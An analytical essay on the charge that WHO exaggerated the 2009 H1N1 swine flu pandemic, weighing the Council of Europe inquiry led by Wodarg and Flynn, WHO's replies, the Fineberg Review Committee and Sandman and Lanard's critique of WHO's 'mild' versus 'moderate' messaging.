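# The World Health Organization's 2009 swine flu pandemic declaration and the charge of alarmism

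## The Council of Europe's case that the danger was exaggerated

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, declared a pandemic of swine flu, a new H1N1 influenza virus that laboratories had identified that April. The virus killed far fewer people than planners had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

The most formal accusation came from the Council of Europe, a body of 47 states that works on human rights and democracy and is separate from the European Union. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of national parliaments, who can hold hearings and pass non-binding resolutions. Between December 2009 and June 2010, the Assembly took up the complaint that WHO had frightened the world without good reason.

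Wolfgang Wodarg and Paul Flynn led the case but made somewhat different arguments. Wodarg, a German doctor and epidemiologist, argued that drug companies had got a mild flu relabelled as a pandemic to sell vaccine. Flynn, the British Labour MP who wrote the Assembly's report, accused WHO of secrecy, of overrating the danger, and of causing waste and needless fear. In the report he raised only a suspicion that drug companies had steered the decision, but he went further in his speeches.

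### Wodarg's charge

On 18 December 2009, Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues tabled a three-paragraph motion, *Faked Pandemics* (2009). Its fourteen signatories came from ten countries and included Socialists, Christian Democrats and Liberals, so the motion can't be attributed to one political family. They stated as fact that drug companies had influenced scientists and health agencies "to alarm governments worldwide" in order to promote patented drugs and vaccines, and that governments had then squandered scarce money and exposed millions of healthy people to unknown side effects. They treated the 2005–06 alarm over H5N1, or bird flu, as an earlier round of the same campaign. They cited no evidence. They asked for immediate investigations "on the consequences", which is odd because the dispute was about the cause.

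Wodarg (2010) made the full argument at a public hearing in Strasbourg on 26 January 2010, where he spoke as an outside expert, having lost his seat in the German election of September 2009. He began with the severity of the disease. In Flensburg, a town of under 100,000 people where he had set up a monitoring scheme, he said that at least a tenth of the population fell ill in an ordinary winter and that, by WHO's estimate, 10 to 13 people would die of influenza. He said that Mexico had fewer than 1,000 cases and about 11 attributable deaths, in a region of some 20 million people, when the panic broke out. People over 60 rarely caught the new flu, which suggested to him that they had been exposed to a similar virus before.

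Wodarg also argued that WHO "held the trigger" for vaccine contracts. After the bird flu scare, governments had signed contracts, most of them secret, that reserved vaccine for a future pandemic and took effect when WHO declared one. Manufacturers had meanwhile developed a second line of vaccines, which used patented adjuvants (additives that strengthen the immune response) or new methods of growing the virus. Only a few firms could make these vaccines, which cost far more than seasonal vaccine. Citing unnamed analysts, Wodarg put the bill at 18 billion US dollars. He added that the adjuvants might provoke autoimmune disease, and that nobody had run trials long enough to exclude a cancer risk from vaccines grown in fast-multiplying cells.

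He argued that a changed definition of a pandemic linked the mild flu to the contracts. He read out the definition in Germany's 2007 national pandemic plan, which required infection and death rates "several orders of magnitude" above those of seasonal flu. H1N1 came nowhere near that, so he concluded that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold just beforehand. That claim depends on an altered web page and on what WHO's own planning documents had said.

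The German wording Wodarg read out is weaker evidence than he wanted, because by that standard the 1968–69 flu was not a pandemic either. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) later printed WHO's written answers to the inquiry, which put deaths in that pandemic at about a million, compared with 250,000 to 500,000 in an average year of seasonal flu.

His comparison of Flensburg with Mexico has a similar fault. It sets an estimate of all influenza deaths in Flensburg over a whole season against a count of the deaths that doctors in Mexico had identified and attributed to influenza in the first weeks of an outbreak. WHO told the inquiry that statisticians estimate seasonal flu deaths afterwards, from excess deaths, and that these estimates run well above the number of laboratory-confirmed cases.

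Wodarg's best evidence dated from before the declaration. On 19 May 2009, three weeks earlier, the Associated Press reported that China, Britain, Japan and a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be very cautious about announcing a pandemic, because a premature announcement could cause worldwide panic and confusion. But these governments were worried about how the public would react to the word "pandemic", and nothing in the report as Wodarg quoted it suggests that they suspected a sales campaign.

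The central charge was that companies caused the declaration. Wodarg showed that they stood to gain from it and that WHO's decision released the money, but he did not name an official who had yielded to a company or an adviser who had changed a vote. He ended by listing questions for an investigation to answer, including who was behind the decision and who took part in it, although his December motion had already blamed the companies.

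### The Strasbourg hearing

Wodarg had wanted the whole Assembly to debate the issue that same week. Members voted this down by 96 to 82 on 25 January because a few days did not give them time to prepare a text (Mara, 2010, *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic*). The health committee went ahead with its hearing the next morning, with Wodarg and three other speakers.

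Keiji Fukuda, the special adviser on pandemic influenza to WHO's Director-General, answered for the organisation. He told the committee that nobody can predict a pandemic's severity in its first months and that the 1918 pandemic had also begun mildly, according to CIDRAP's *European hearing airs WHO pandemic response, critics' charges* (2010). He compared the decision to treating a patient's chest pain before it becomes severe. The outside experts who advised on the declaration had unanimously agreed that H1N1 met the criteria. Fukuda denied any improper influence by industry.

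Luc Hessel, speaking for the European vaccine manufacturers, said that the firms had done what governments asked of them and had given 160 million doses to developing countries, according to Mara (2010) in *Under Scrutiny, WHO, Pharma Seek To Explain “Dangerous Nonsense” Of Pandemic*. He also said that governments had made most of their purchase agreements in the third quarter of 2009, after the declaration. This rebuts part of Wodarg's account, in which contracts signed years earlier would take effect once a pandemic was declared. It does little to rebut the rest, since a firm can anticipate orders before signing them.

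Wodarg's ally on the panel was Ulrich Keil, a chronic disease epidemiologist at the University of Münster who directed a WHO collaborating centre there. Keil complained that governments were spending heavily on threats that had come to nothing (SARS, bird flu, now swine flu) while smoking, obesity and heart disease killed far more people. That argument holds up whether or not anyone had corrupted WHO. His claim that the H1N1 virus had been known for decades was weaker. The 2009 virus belonged to a long-known family but was a new strain, as Fukuda replied. Flynn's report later supported Fukuda on this point, noting that the virus descended from animal viruses and was unrelated to the human H1N1 strains in circulation since 1977.

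CIDRAP reported that many committee members echoed Wodarg and Keil, but a few defended WHO and told Wodarg to prove his accusations. Journalists at the press conference afterwards also pressed him for proof. One parliamentarian said he preferred caution because people would blame politicians if even one person died without vaccine, and added that he owned no drug company shares.

### Flynn's report

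On 29 January the Assembly referred the motion to its Social, Health and Family Affairs Committee. The committee made Flynn, one of the motion's fourteen signatories, its rapporteur, the member who investigates and drafts the report. He told the BMJ, the British medical journal, that he wanted to establish how WHO had assessed the risks, according to Watson (2010) in *Council of Europe launches investigation into H1N1 pandemic*.

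The committee held a second hearing, in Paris, on 29 March. Tom Jefferson of the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, told it that only 7 to 15 per cent of people with flu symptoms have influenza, so vaccines could prevent only a small part of what the public calls flu. Ewa Kopacz, the Polish health minister, said her government had bought almost no vaccine because manufacturers wanted two to three times the seasonal price and required the state to accept liability for side effects. In April Flynn and the committee's chair visited WHO in Geneva, and in May WHO sent written answers to their questions.

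Flynn presented his report on 4 June, and the committee adopted it the same day. Fiona Godlee, editor of the BMJ, told members in Paris that her journal had just reported that scientists who wrote WHO guidance had taken drug company money. Flynn groups his criticism under three concerns, and his case is more careful than Wodarg's.

The first argument is that WHO's response was out of proportion to the threat, because it kept its highest alert in force when the evidence already pointed to a moderate disease. According to Flynn, the British health department first announced that it expected about 65,000 deaths, then cut the estimate to 1,000 at the start of 2010. France, which had recorded 312 deaths, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and cancelled 50 million. By March it had vaccinated 5.7 million people, and it held 25 million doses due to expire at the end of the year. Flynn also quotes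 Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, as saying that the plans he worked on had always assumed a severe event, and that moving to Phase 6, the top of the alert scale, was meant to make governments carry them out.

This last point is the strongest in the report. WHO could fairly reply that Phase 6 described how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. But if national plans for a catastrophe depended on Phase 6, a health ministry would have read the declaration as a statement about severity, whatever the phase's formal definition.

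Flynn also objected to WHO's secrecy. The Director-General declared the pandemic on the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whose names WHO would not release, saying it had to protect their privacy and shield them from pressure. Flynn thought that the right of 800 million Europeans to know outweighed the privacy of a few advisers. It's hard to disagree with him, because without the names, critics could not judge the experts' conflicts of interest and had to trust WHO's own checks.

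Flynn's third concern was what WHO and governments told the public. He argued that comparisons with bird flu and the 1918 pandemic had led people to expect disaster, and that officials had not conveyed how uncertain they were. He warned that after so many false alarms, people might not listen to the authorities when a worse disease came.

Flynn also makes several concessions in the report that news coverage left out. He grants that WHO may not have meant its revised wording to speed up the declaration, though he calls the timing highly inappropriate. He writes that, because WHO withheld the names, any research into conflicts of interest "depends entirely on the results of investigative journalism". He declines to judge whether the member states had acted properly, says he did not look into the European Union's bodies in detail, and accepts that a pandemic's severity can be known only in retrospect.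 He also notes that most of the dead seemed to be younger people, some of them previously healthy, which is not the pattern of an ordinary flu season.

### What the Assembly adopted and what the press printed

The full Assembly debated the report on 24 June 2010 and adopted Resolution 1749, PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). The Assembly said it was alarmed at how WHO, the European Union's health authorities and national governments had handled the pandemic. It found "grave shortcomings" in the openness of decisions, which had raised concerns about the "possible influence" of the drug industry. It also said there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the seriousness of the pandemic "at the outset".

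Most of the resolution consists of requests. Of WHO and the other health authorities the Assembly asked that they:

- publish the declarations of interest of all their experts and keep anyone with a conflict out of sensitive decisions
- hear contrary views, including those of non-governmental organisations
- agree openly on common definitions of an influenza pandemic
- work with the media to avoid scaremongering, and share the results of their reviews.

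The Assembly called on governments to review their own handling of the pandemic if they had not already done so, build safeguards against vested interests, and stop manufacturers from profiting unduly from health scares or passing their liabilities to the state. It suggested a public fund for independent research, possibly financed by a compulsory levy on industry. It also asked governments to give WHO stable funding, which suggests it did not see the organisation as a front for drug companies. In a companion text, Recommendation 1929 (PACE, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, 2010), it urged the Council's Committee of Ministers to start work on a code of good governance in health.

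The Assembly's resolution did not call the pandemic fake or claim that companies had brought about the declaration. Those claims made up Wodarg's entire motion, but the committee dropped them. The members also softened Flynn's draft slightly, changing a feared "plummet" in public confidence to a "drop" and "unjustified scares and fears" to "unjustified fears".

Newspapers worked from a press release that PACE (2010) issued on the day of the debate, rather than from the adopted text. The release gave the adopted wording as "vastly overrated by WHO", which used the draft's verb and left off "at the outset". It also quoted the phrase "scares and fears", which was no longer in the final text. AFP's *Council of Europe calls for WHO flu handling probe* (2010) and The Pharma Letter's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) repeated the misquotation. Leaving off "at the outset" extended the criticism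 to the whole year, whereas the adopted text said that WHO overestimated the danger in the weeks when it knew least.

Headlines strayed further from the resolution. In *Council of Europe Reviews WHO Flu Handling Strategy*, Muppala (2010) wrote that the Council had ordered a probe, which it had no power to do; its members had welcomed reviews already under way and asked for more. The PharmaTimes headline *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”* came from Flynn, who called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was" and the vaccination programme "placebo medicine on a large scale" when he presented the report on 4 June. Neither phrase is in the resolution, but PACE (2010) included both in its press release, so reporters aren't solely to blame for the discrepancy.

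### How good an inquiry it was

The committee could invite people and question them, but it could not make WHO produce documents. WHO declined to disclose the names and interests of its advisers, which mattered most. More than 200 members of the European Parliament had called for a comparable committee of investigation, as The Malta Independent (2010) reported, but the Parliament decided on 20 May against setting one up.

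The investigation's choice of people was lopsided. Flynn, who led it, had already signed a motion that stated the verdict. Two other signatories, Mike Hancock of Britain and Jean Huss of Luxembourg, spoke against WHO in the June debate. *Contestation and the Council of Europe* (Abeysinghe, 2015), the main scholarly study of the proceedings, quotes five people from the March hearing besides Flynn, all five of them hostile to WHO. The Council's committee heard no member of WHO's Emergency Committee because WHO would not name them.

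The central finding is that WHO vastly overestimated the danger at the outset. Showing this requires both WHO's early estimate and the true toll, and Flynn's memorandum gives neither. It contains no WHO forecast of deaths from the 2009 virus. The closest figure is a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths, which the inquiry put to WHO in its questions, but that was a planning figure for a future pandemic. Flynn also records WHO's reply that it had consistently called the impact moderate.

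He reports that reliable estimates of the true toll would take one or two years after the pandemic's end, and the Assembly voted while the pandemic was still officially going on. The death count he had covered only confirmed deaths, about 18,000 worldwide. By his own figures, Britain had registered fewer than 5,000 cases and 360 deaths by January 2010, which would imply a death rate above 7 per cent. That rate is implausibly high, so the register had probably missed nearly everyone who caught the virus. If so, a count of confirmed deaths from the same kind of source cannot be a full toll either.

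"Overwhelming" was too strong a word in June 2010, but there was decent evidence that the disease had turned out to be moderate and that WHO had been slow to say so in terms the public could use.

Jefferson's testimony weakened the committee's case, though Flynn seems not to have noticed. If surveillance cannot tell influenza from the many other infections with similar symptoms, nobody can know that this influenza was milder than the last one. Abeysinghe points to a related inconsistency: the inquiry drew on an expert who thought nobody could define an influenza pandemic, then asked WHO to agree on a definition. WHO answered in writing that the share of flu-like illness caused by influenza varies with season and place, and had reached 70 per cent in some surveillance during the pandemic.

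Some of the financial evidence was also imprecise. Flynn illustrates vaccine profits by citing 7.8 billion euros for the French firm Sanofi-Aventis, but that was the net profit of the entire group.

In the June debate, Flynn told the Assembly, "We are not accusing anyone of any wrongdoing", but he also said that only the drug companies and vaccine makers had benefited from the decision. He called the declaration a foolish act with no scientific basis. A passage that Abeysinghe attributes to Flynn's interim memorandum of March goes much further, saying that the exaggeration was perhaps "neither a mistake nor a coincidence" and that the industry had its people inside WHO. No such sentence appears in the June report. A listener would still have come away from the proceedings with Wodarg's theory. Hancock told the same debate that nearly all of WHO's advisers were or had been in the pay of drug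 companies, but he did not list them.

In March Flynn listed SARS, the millennium bug, bird flu and, "up to a point", AIDS as past false alarms, though AIDS had by then killed more than 25 million people. SARS is on the list because it killed few. WHO considered it a public health victory because international effort had stopped the epidemic, as Fukuda had told the committee in January. When people act on a warning in time, it often looks like a false alarm afterwards. The inquiry had no way of distinguishing successful warnings from false alarms, and it didn't try to find one.

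Few members of the Assembly defended WHO. One who did, the French member Rouquet, objected that wanting to know everything before acting could mean not acting at all. After the January hearing, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman told CIDRAP that the critics seemed unable to distinguish a fake pandemic from a real one that had so far been less severe than it might have been. His criticism applies more to Wodarg than to Flynn. Sandman also thought the critics were right that WHO had been slow to admit the disease was mild and had quietly dropped severity from the factors it weighed. He thought that by conceding neither point, WHO made their worse arguments more credible.

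The inquiry was most useful on openness. Its powers were weak, so it deserves credit for getting as far as anyone could by asking. It put on the public record that WHO would not name the people on whose advice the world's governments had acted. It also found a problem with the Review Committee that WHO had set up to examine its handling of the pandemic. The committee's chairman was Harvey Fineberg, an American who had co-written a critical study of the failed 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. Flynn welcomed that choice but noted, citing the BMJ, that some of the reviewers apparently also belonged to the Emergency Committee whose advice they were to examine, including the Emergency Committee's chair.

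## The case that WHO acted properly

In June 2009 a new influenza virus was spreading on several continents, some of the people it killed had been young and healthy, and nobody knew how many more would die. WHO's defenders argue that critics should judge the declaration by what officials knew then, not by the death toll estimated afterwards. WHO officials made this argument first, and some flu scientists joined them. The Review Committee under Harvey Fineberg, which had read WHO's internal files, endorsed the argument in May 2011.

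### WHO's answers

On 14 January 2010, before the Strasbourg hearing, Keiji Fukuda told reporters that the charge of a false pandemic was "scientifically wrong and historically inaccurate", according to CIDRAP News' *WHO, vaccine group deny pandemic scare charges* (2010). At the hearing he described what WHO had known in the spring of 2009, according to UN News' *Senior UN health official refutes accusations of inflating risk of H1N1*. Laboratory tests had shown that antibodies to the H1N1 viruses already in circulation did not react to the new one. Investigators had found the virus passing from person to person in community outbreaks, which he called the most important information. In Mexico it had killed some previously healthy young people and put others on ventilators. The virus reached 120 countries and territories in about eight weeks.

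Fukuda also stressed that WHO had waited. Margaret Chan, its Director-General, declared an international health emergency on 25 April under the International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007 that governs how states and WHO respond to outbreaks. On 29 April WHO moved to Phase 5, one step short of a pandemic, and stayed there for six weeks. Wodarg had quoted the governments that urged WHO in May to be cautious, but their pressure counts against his theory. WHO waited another three weeks, when an organisation working for the vaccine makers would have had reason to hurry.

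Three months later, on 12 April 2010, Fukuda conceded that WHO "did not convey the uncertainty" and that many people had taken this for a lack of openness, according to CIDRAP News' *Expert panel begins review of WHO's pandemic response* (2010). He also said that WHO had never doubted that this was a pandemic. The two statements are consistent, because WHO was sure how far the virus had spread but unsure how many people it would kill.

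In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, the BMJ report that Godlee had described in Paris, the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010) also faulted WHO for not disclosing its advisers' industry ties. Chan answered the report in her main reply, the letter *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (Chan, 2010), where she wrote that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decisions. She accepted that the BMJ was right to ask hard questions and that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry.

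Nobody outside WHO can check a statement about Chan's motives, but anyone can check what she said when she announced the pandemic on 11 June 2009. As she later pointed out, she said then that deaths were few and that WHO did not expect a sudden jump in severe or fatal cases. This is good evidence against the Assembly's finding that WHO "vastly overestimated" the danger "at the outset". It doesn't answer Flynn's point that national plans depended on Phase 6, whatever Chan said in her speech.

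Chan also argued that WHO raised the alert according to virological and epidemiological criteria that are hard to bend, "no matter what the motive". This counts against the charge that someone pressured WHO in June, but not against the charge that someone had loosened the criteria beforehand. Chan's reply to the second charge was that WHO had finalised the criteria in February 2009, before the new virus was known.

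### The flu scientists in Nature

In June 2010 *Nature* published a reply to the BMJ and Flynn, *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*. The reporter, Butler, openly took WHO's side and quoted three American scientists in support.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said that WHO's advice had been sound and had reflected the state of scientific opinion. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he thought it ironic that people were attacking WHO for preparing for a severe pandemic while they watched the results of "best-case scenario planning" in the Gulf of Mexico. Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, responded to the BMJ's report that three scientists behind WHO's 2004 guidance on flu vaccines and antiviral drugs had industry ties. He said that a panel of 22 had contributed to the document, and that it was naive to think three people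 had controlled it.

David Ozonoff, an epidemiologist at Boston University, objected that the BMJ had smeared these scientists by insinuating that they would have given different advice without the money. Cohen and Carter answered that this was his reading and "not necessarily ours". But his reading was fair, because they had called it a key question whether drug companies "had supporters inside the emergency committee" who pressed WHO to declare a pandemic. Osterholm's argument is less convincing, because the three scientists were credited with writing the document's annexes, including those on antivirals and vaccines, and an author has more say than one of 22 panel members.

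Cohen and Carter had written that the declaration triggered the vaccine contracts. Butler's best point in reply was that Britain, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large orders weeks before 11 June, and that the United States had ordered $649 million worth of vaccine antigen (the ingredient that provokes immunity) on 22 May. Cohen and Carter conceded that he was right. But he went too far in concluding that the Emergency Committee could not have influenced these orders "in any way". Before the American order, the committee had advised Chan on the emergency of 25 April, and its chair had taken part in the consultation on Phase 5. The June declaration did not set off these purchases, but WHO's earlier alarms may still have influenced them.

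The BMJ and its critics disagreed less about the warning itself. Cohen and Carter concluded that the pandemic could have been far worse and that planning for the worst "remains a sensible approach".

### Judging a warning by what was known

WHO's defenders argue that health agencies can see within weeks that a new flu virus is spreading but need months to learn how severe it is. Governments can't wait that long to order vaccine, so they risk either preparing for a severe pandemic that turns out mild, which wastes money and frightens people, or failing to prepare for one that turns out severe, which leads to more deaths. The defenders consider the second error much worse and conclude that governments should prepare.

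The Review Committee relied on the same reasoning. It held that critics could reasonably judge WHO only on what was known at the time, and found that severity remained very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine. It traced the choice to the "core values" of public health, whose officials believe it is better to err on the side of safety when a threat is uncertain and potentially serious.

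Preparing for a severe pandemic makes sense when the chance of one, multiplied by the harm that preparing would prevent, is greater than the cost of preparing. If that harm is twenty times the cost, any chance above one in twenty is enough, so the policy can be right even if the outcome is mild nearly nineteen times out of twenty. This is why defenders regard the low death toll as weak evidence against WHO.

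The defence is also open to attack because "err on the side of safety" leaves out the cost of preparing. Any new flu virus might turn out like the 1918 virus, so without some estimate of cost the principle would justify the highest alarm every time. The Review Committee did not try to estimate the cost, and Fineberg wrote in his preface that the report was not an evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of the response.

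Another weakness is that the chance of a severe pandemic changes as evidence comes in, so the rule that justifies WHO's decision in June 2009 also required WHO to reconsider it. The Review Committee described rapid adaptation to new circumstances as a hallmark of sound public health practice. Yet the Emergency Committee did not meet between 11 June and 8 September 2009, when governments were learning how the virus behaved and, according to the vaccine makers, signing most of their contracts. WHO did not end the emergency until 10 August 2010. It had a reason to wait for the last few months, because the Emergency Committee wanted to see what happened in the southern winter. But the lack of evidence in June 2009 is a much better defence of the declaration than of WHO's conduct over the following fourteen months.

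The committee also applied its own rule loosely when it cited a scenario that the American president's science advisers released in August 2009 to show that experts had reason to fear a severe pandemic. Chan could not have relied on that scenario in June, but it does help WHO's case for keeping the alarm going.

### The Review Committee

Chan proposed the review herself in January 2010, and WHO's Executive Board agreed. The Regulations were due for their first review that year anyway, so one committee did both reviews. It had to assess how the Regulations were working and how the pandemic had been handled, including WHO's part in the response, and draw lessons for future emergencies.

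The 29 members first met in Geneva on 12 April 2010 and elected Fineberg as chair. They were not WHO staff and WHO did not pay them. Chan asked them for a "frank and critical assessment". According to WHO's *Transcript of press briefing at the Palais des Nations, Geneva* (2010), Fineberg told reporters two days later that the members would have free access to WHO's staff and documents, and that they wanted to identify lessons and did not intend "to point a finger at wrongdoers". That aim was sensible for reviewing a treaty but odd for investigating an accusation of corruption, although the committee did eventually take up the accusation.

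The committee's report appeared in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). The committee held its plenary sessions in front of governments, non-governmental organisations and the press, and deliberated in private. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. Flynn, Godlee and Jefferson gave evidence, as did a journalist from *Le Monde*, executives from Novartis, Roche and Sanofi Pasteur, and health officials from countries including Mexico, Senegal and Viet Nam. In April, Fineberg had asked reporters which critics of WHO they called, because he wanted to hear from the informed ones.

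*WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (Mara, 2010) reports that most witnesses at the review committee's summer session either thanked WHO or attacked it for secrecy. Godlee told the committee that the anonymity surrounding WHO's decisions was "egregious". In March 2011, before finishing its review, the committee published its draft conclusions and invited comments. *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (Saez, 2011) reports that 12 to 20 speakers responded in person and that the committee received another 20 to 30 comments.

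The committee reached three conclusions and made 15 recommendations. Its first conclusion was that the Regulations had helped the world prepare, but that most countries were not on course to meet their obligations. Of the 128 states that answered a questionnaire, 58 per cent had a national plan to build the required capacities, and as few as 10 per cent had fully built them.

The committee's second conclusion was that WHO had "performed well in many ways", faced systemic difficulties and shown some shortcomings. The committee found "no evidence of malfeasance". It praised WHO for convening the Emergency Committee within 48 hours, developing the first candidate vaccine viruses within 32 days of the emergency declaration, and sending more than 3 million courses of antiviral drugs to 72 countries. It then listed thirteen difficulties and shortcomings, including confusion over the definition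 of a pandemic, the lack of a consistent measure of severity, poor handling of advisers' conflicts of interest, and the decision to stop routine press conferences after the declaration.

Third, the committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. "We were lucky this time", Fineberg wrote. The committee proposed an emergency fund of at least 100 million US dollars and a reserve of health workers for WHO to send to countries that asked for help.

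One of the listed shortcomings concerns how WHO made its decisions. The full Emergency Committee was due to meet on 29 April 2009, but Chan instead held a teleconference with only its chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, and WHO moved from Phase 4 to Phase 5. The reviewers called this "a critical point of decision-making" and recommended that WHO invite every member to all major deliberations in future. The lapse is awkward for WHO because much of its defence is that it followed its experts. It does less to discredit the June declaration, since the full committee met four times before then and, by Fukuda's account, agreed unanimously that the virus met the criteria.

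### How independent the committee was

WHO convened the committee, chose its members, provided its support staff and wrote its briefing notes. At the April press conference, Frank Jordans of the Associated Press asked how people who advised WHO, most of whom also worked for governments, could write anything critical of it. Fineberg distinguished conflicts of interest, by which he meant financial stakes, from biases, which he said come from past work or stated views. He said committees should try to exclude people with financial conflicts, but that biases usually came with expertise, so members should disclose them and step aside from discussions of their own work. When Jordans asked how many members had helped draw up the pandemic phases, Fineberg didn't know.

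In the BMJ, Cohen and Carter counted some 13 of the 29 reviewers on the Regulations' own list of experts and wrote that critics might find this "somewhat incestuous". Their count does not support Flynn's claim about the overlap with the Emergency Committee, because the list is a pool of about 160 specialists from many fields, and the only Emergency Committee member they identified among the reviewers was its chair, John Mackenzie. The count also understates the reviewers' ties to WHO, since CIDRAP News reported that WHO had chosen all of them from this list or from its other committees. But belonging to a pool of experts is weak evidence of loyalty, particularly as member states nominate many of the people in it.

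Mackenzie's place on the panel was a real problem. He had chaired the Emergency Committee, which advised Chan, and was one of the three people she consulted on 29 April. At the reviewers' first meeting he reported to them as the committee's chair while also being a reviewer himself, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). WHO announced on 21 June that he had resigned, along with Anthony Evans, an aviation medicine specialist who had also worked closely with WHO during the pandemic. CIDRAP News' *Two who helped WHO's pandemic response quit review panel* (2010) reported that both would remain available as expert witnesses. Fineberg said they had wanted to avoid being "reviewer of their own earlier actions", according to CTV News' *Experts resign from WHO swine flu review panel*. They were right to resign,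 but WHO should have seen the problem before it appointed Mackenzie. He left 17 days after the BMJ pointed it out, and by then the review's working groups had held two rounds of calls.

Two more members left later, and 25 signed off on the report. By my count from WHO's *IHR Review Committee Members* (2011), 17 of the 25 were serving in health ministries or public health agencies, from the United States and China to Samoa. This seems to me a more serious objection than the list of experts. Many of these people had managed the pandemic response in their own countries, and a finding that WHO had overreacted would have implied that they had too. The committee attributed WHO's decisions to the belief that it is better to err on the side of safety, and these officials shared that belief. Disclosure and recusal do little to correct a bias that most of the panel has.

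Even so, there are good reasons to trust the committee's findings. Its members could read WHO's internal documents and question its staff, which the Council of Europe could not do. They heard public testimony from WHO's most prominent critics. They accepted much of the criticism, including complaints about the secrecy over the Emergency Committee's names and the weak rules on conflicts of interest, and faulted WHO for failing to acknowledge that some of it was legitimate. They also disclosed the teleconference of 29 April, which a panel that wanted to protect WHO would have been unlikely to do. Fineberg's study of the 1976 campaign suggests that he was not inclined to indulge health officials.

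Others who had reason to be sceptical accepted the panel's standing. The BMJ had raised the doubts about the panel's independence, but when the report came out its correspondent, Zarocostas (2011), in *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*, called it an independent review panel. The European Union's disease agency, ECDC, which had given evidence, remarked in *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)* that WHO "certainly did not escape criticism". Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, said the panel enjoyed "complete autonomy", but his assurance deserves less weight because he worked for WHO. The World Health Assembly endorsed the recommendations in May 2011, but this adds little because many of the governments voting had bought the vaccine.

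The finding of no malfeasance is better supported for WHO's own conduct, where the committee had the files, than for the drug companies'. Fineberg had said in April 2010 that judging the industry's conduct was not explicitly part of the committee's mandate, and although its members interviewed company executives, they depended on what those executives chose to tell them. He acknowledged the limit in March 2011, telling reporters that "it is impossible to prove a negative". The committee could say only that it had looked for direct or indirect evidence of commercial influence and found none, and that the wish to prevent deaths explained WHO's actions better.

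## The view that the pandemic was real but badly explained

Peter Sandman, the risk-communication consultant who had faulted both sides after the Strasbourg hearing, developed his position in a long column with Jody Lanard, a specialist in the same field. They published it on 29 June 2010, five days after the Council of Europe's Assembly voted. In *The “Fake Pandemic” Charge Goes Mainstream and WHO’s Credibility Nosedives*, Sandman and Lanard (2010) call the fraud charge absurd and think WHO was right to sound the alarm, but they blame WHO for mainstream opinion beginning to take the charge seriously. In their account, executives, officials and medical reporters first noticed that WHO seemed to be overstating the danger, and then heard the fraud charge, which offered an explanation.

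They accuse WHO of failing to acknowledge that the pandemic was mild, that WHO had reworded its descriptions of flu pandemics, and, until June 2010, that it disclosed too little about its advisers' interests. They consider the first failure the most serious. They admit that "failing to acknowledge" is an overstatement, because WHO had said most of what they wanted to hear somewhere in its millions of words, but their complaint is about its main message.

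They call Flynn's report "utterly bizarre" and treat it as another accusation of fakery. This is unfair, because one of his main complaints, that WHO kept its highest alert in force after the evidence pointed to a moderate disease, is close to their own.

### "Mild" and "moderate"

In a paper published on 11 May 2009, WHO called the disease "overwhelmingly mild outside Mexico", but warned that the data came from only a few countries and that the 1918 pandemic had also begun mildly. Sandman and Lanard think this message was just about perfect, but WHO then stopped calling the outbreak mild.

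The Review Committee explained how that happened. Experts whom WHO consulted in 2008 had favoured a simple scale of mild, moderate and severe. In teleconferences on 1 June 2009, participants worried about the word "mild" and discussed a scale of moderate, aggravated and severe, on which the lowest level was "moderate". On 11 June the Emergency Committee settled on "moderate". In WHO's statement that day (WHO 2009), Chan spoke of pandemics "whether moderate or severe", which left out mild ones.

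WHO called the pandemic "moderate" because most patients recovered without medical care, most hospitals were coping, and national levels of severe illness looked similar to those of an ordinary flu season. These reasons supported "mild" at least as well. One of the 2008 consultations had noted that people used "mild" for past pandemics that were roughly comparable to seasonal flu.

Sandman and Lanard make the same comparison with American figures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the new virus killed between 8,870 and 18,300 Americans in its first year, against about 36,000 in an average flu season. WHO's defenders could reply that the victims were much younger. A study by Cecile Viboud and colleagues counted years of life lost instead of deaths, and put the US loss at about 1.97 million years, compared with 1.69 million in the 1968 pandemic and 2.70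 million in 1957. This is a good reason not to judge the disease by the death toll alone, but it doesn't justify calling the pandemic "moderate", because WHO had long called the 1957 and 1968 pandemics mild or relatively mild.

In her letter to the BMJ, Chan defended WHO by saying it had always told the public that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms. This was true, but Sandman and Lanard answer that most cases are mild in every flu pandemic. Even in 1918, more than 95 per cent of cases in most industrialised places were mild. A pandemic is mild when it causes few deaths and little disruption compared with other pandemics, however sick the typical patient gets. The Review Committee found that WHO had used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, both for patients' illness and for the pandemic as a whole.

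They also weaken Chan's other defence, which cited her 11 June statement that WHO expected no sudden jump in severe cases. She meant that the declaration itself did not signal a jump, but WHO did expect severe cases to multiply as the virus spread, and they did.

In their view, WHO should have said "It's mild, but", followed by three qualifications. The pandemic was mild so far, but the next wave might not be. It was mild in rich countries, but nobody knew what was happening in poor ones. It was mild for most healthy people, but more dangerous for those with certain chronic conditions, and deadlier than seasonal flu for the young and middle-aged. WHO consistently gave all three qualifications but did not say that the pandemic was mild.

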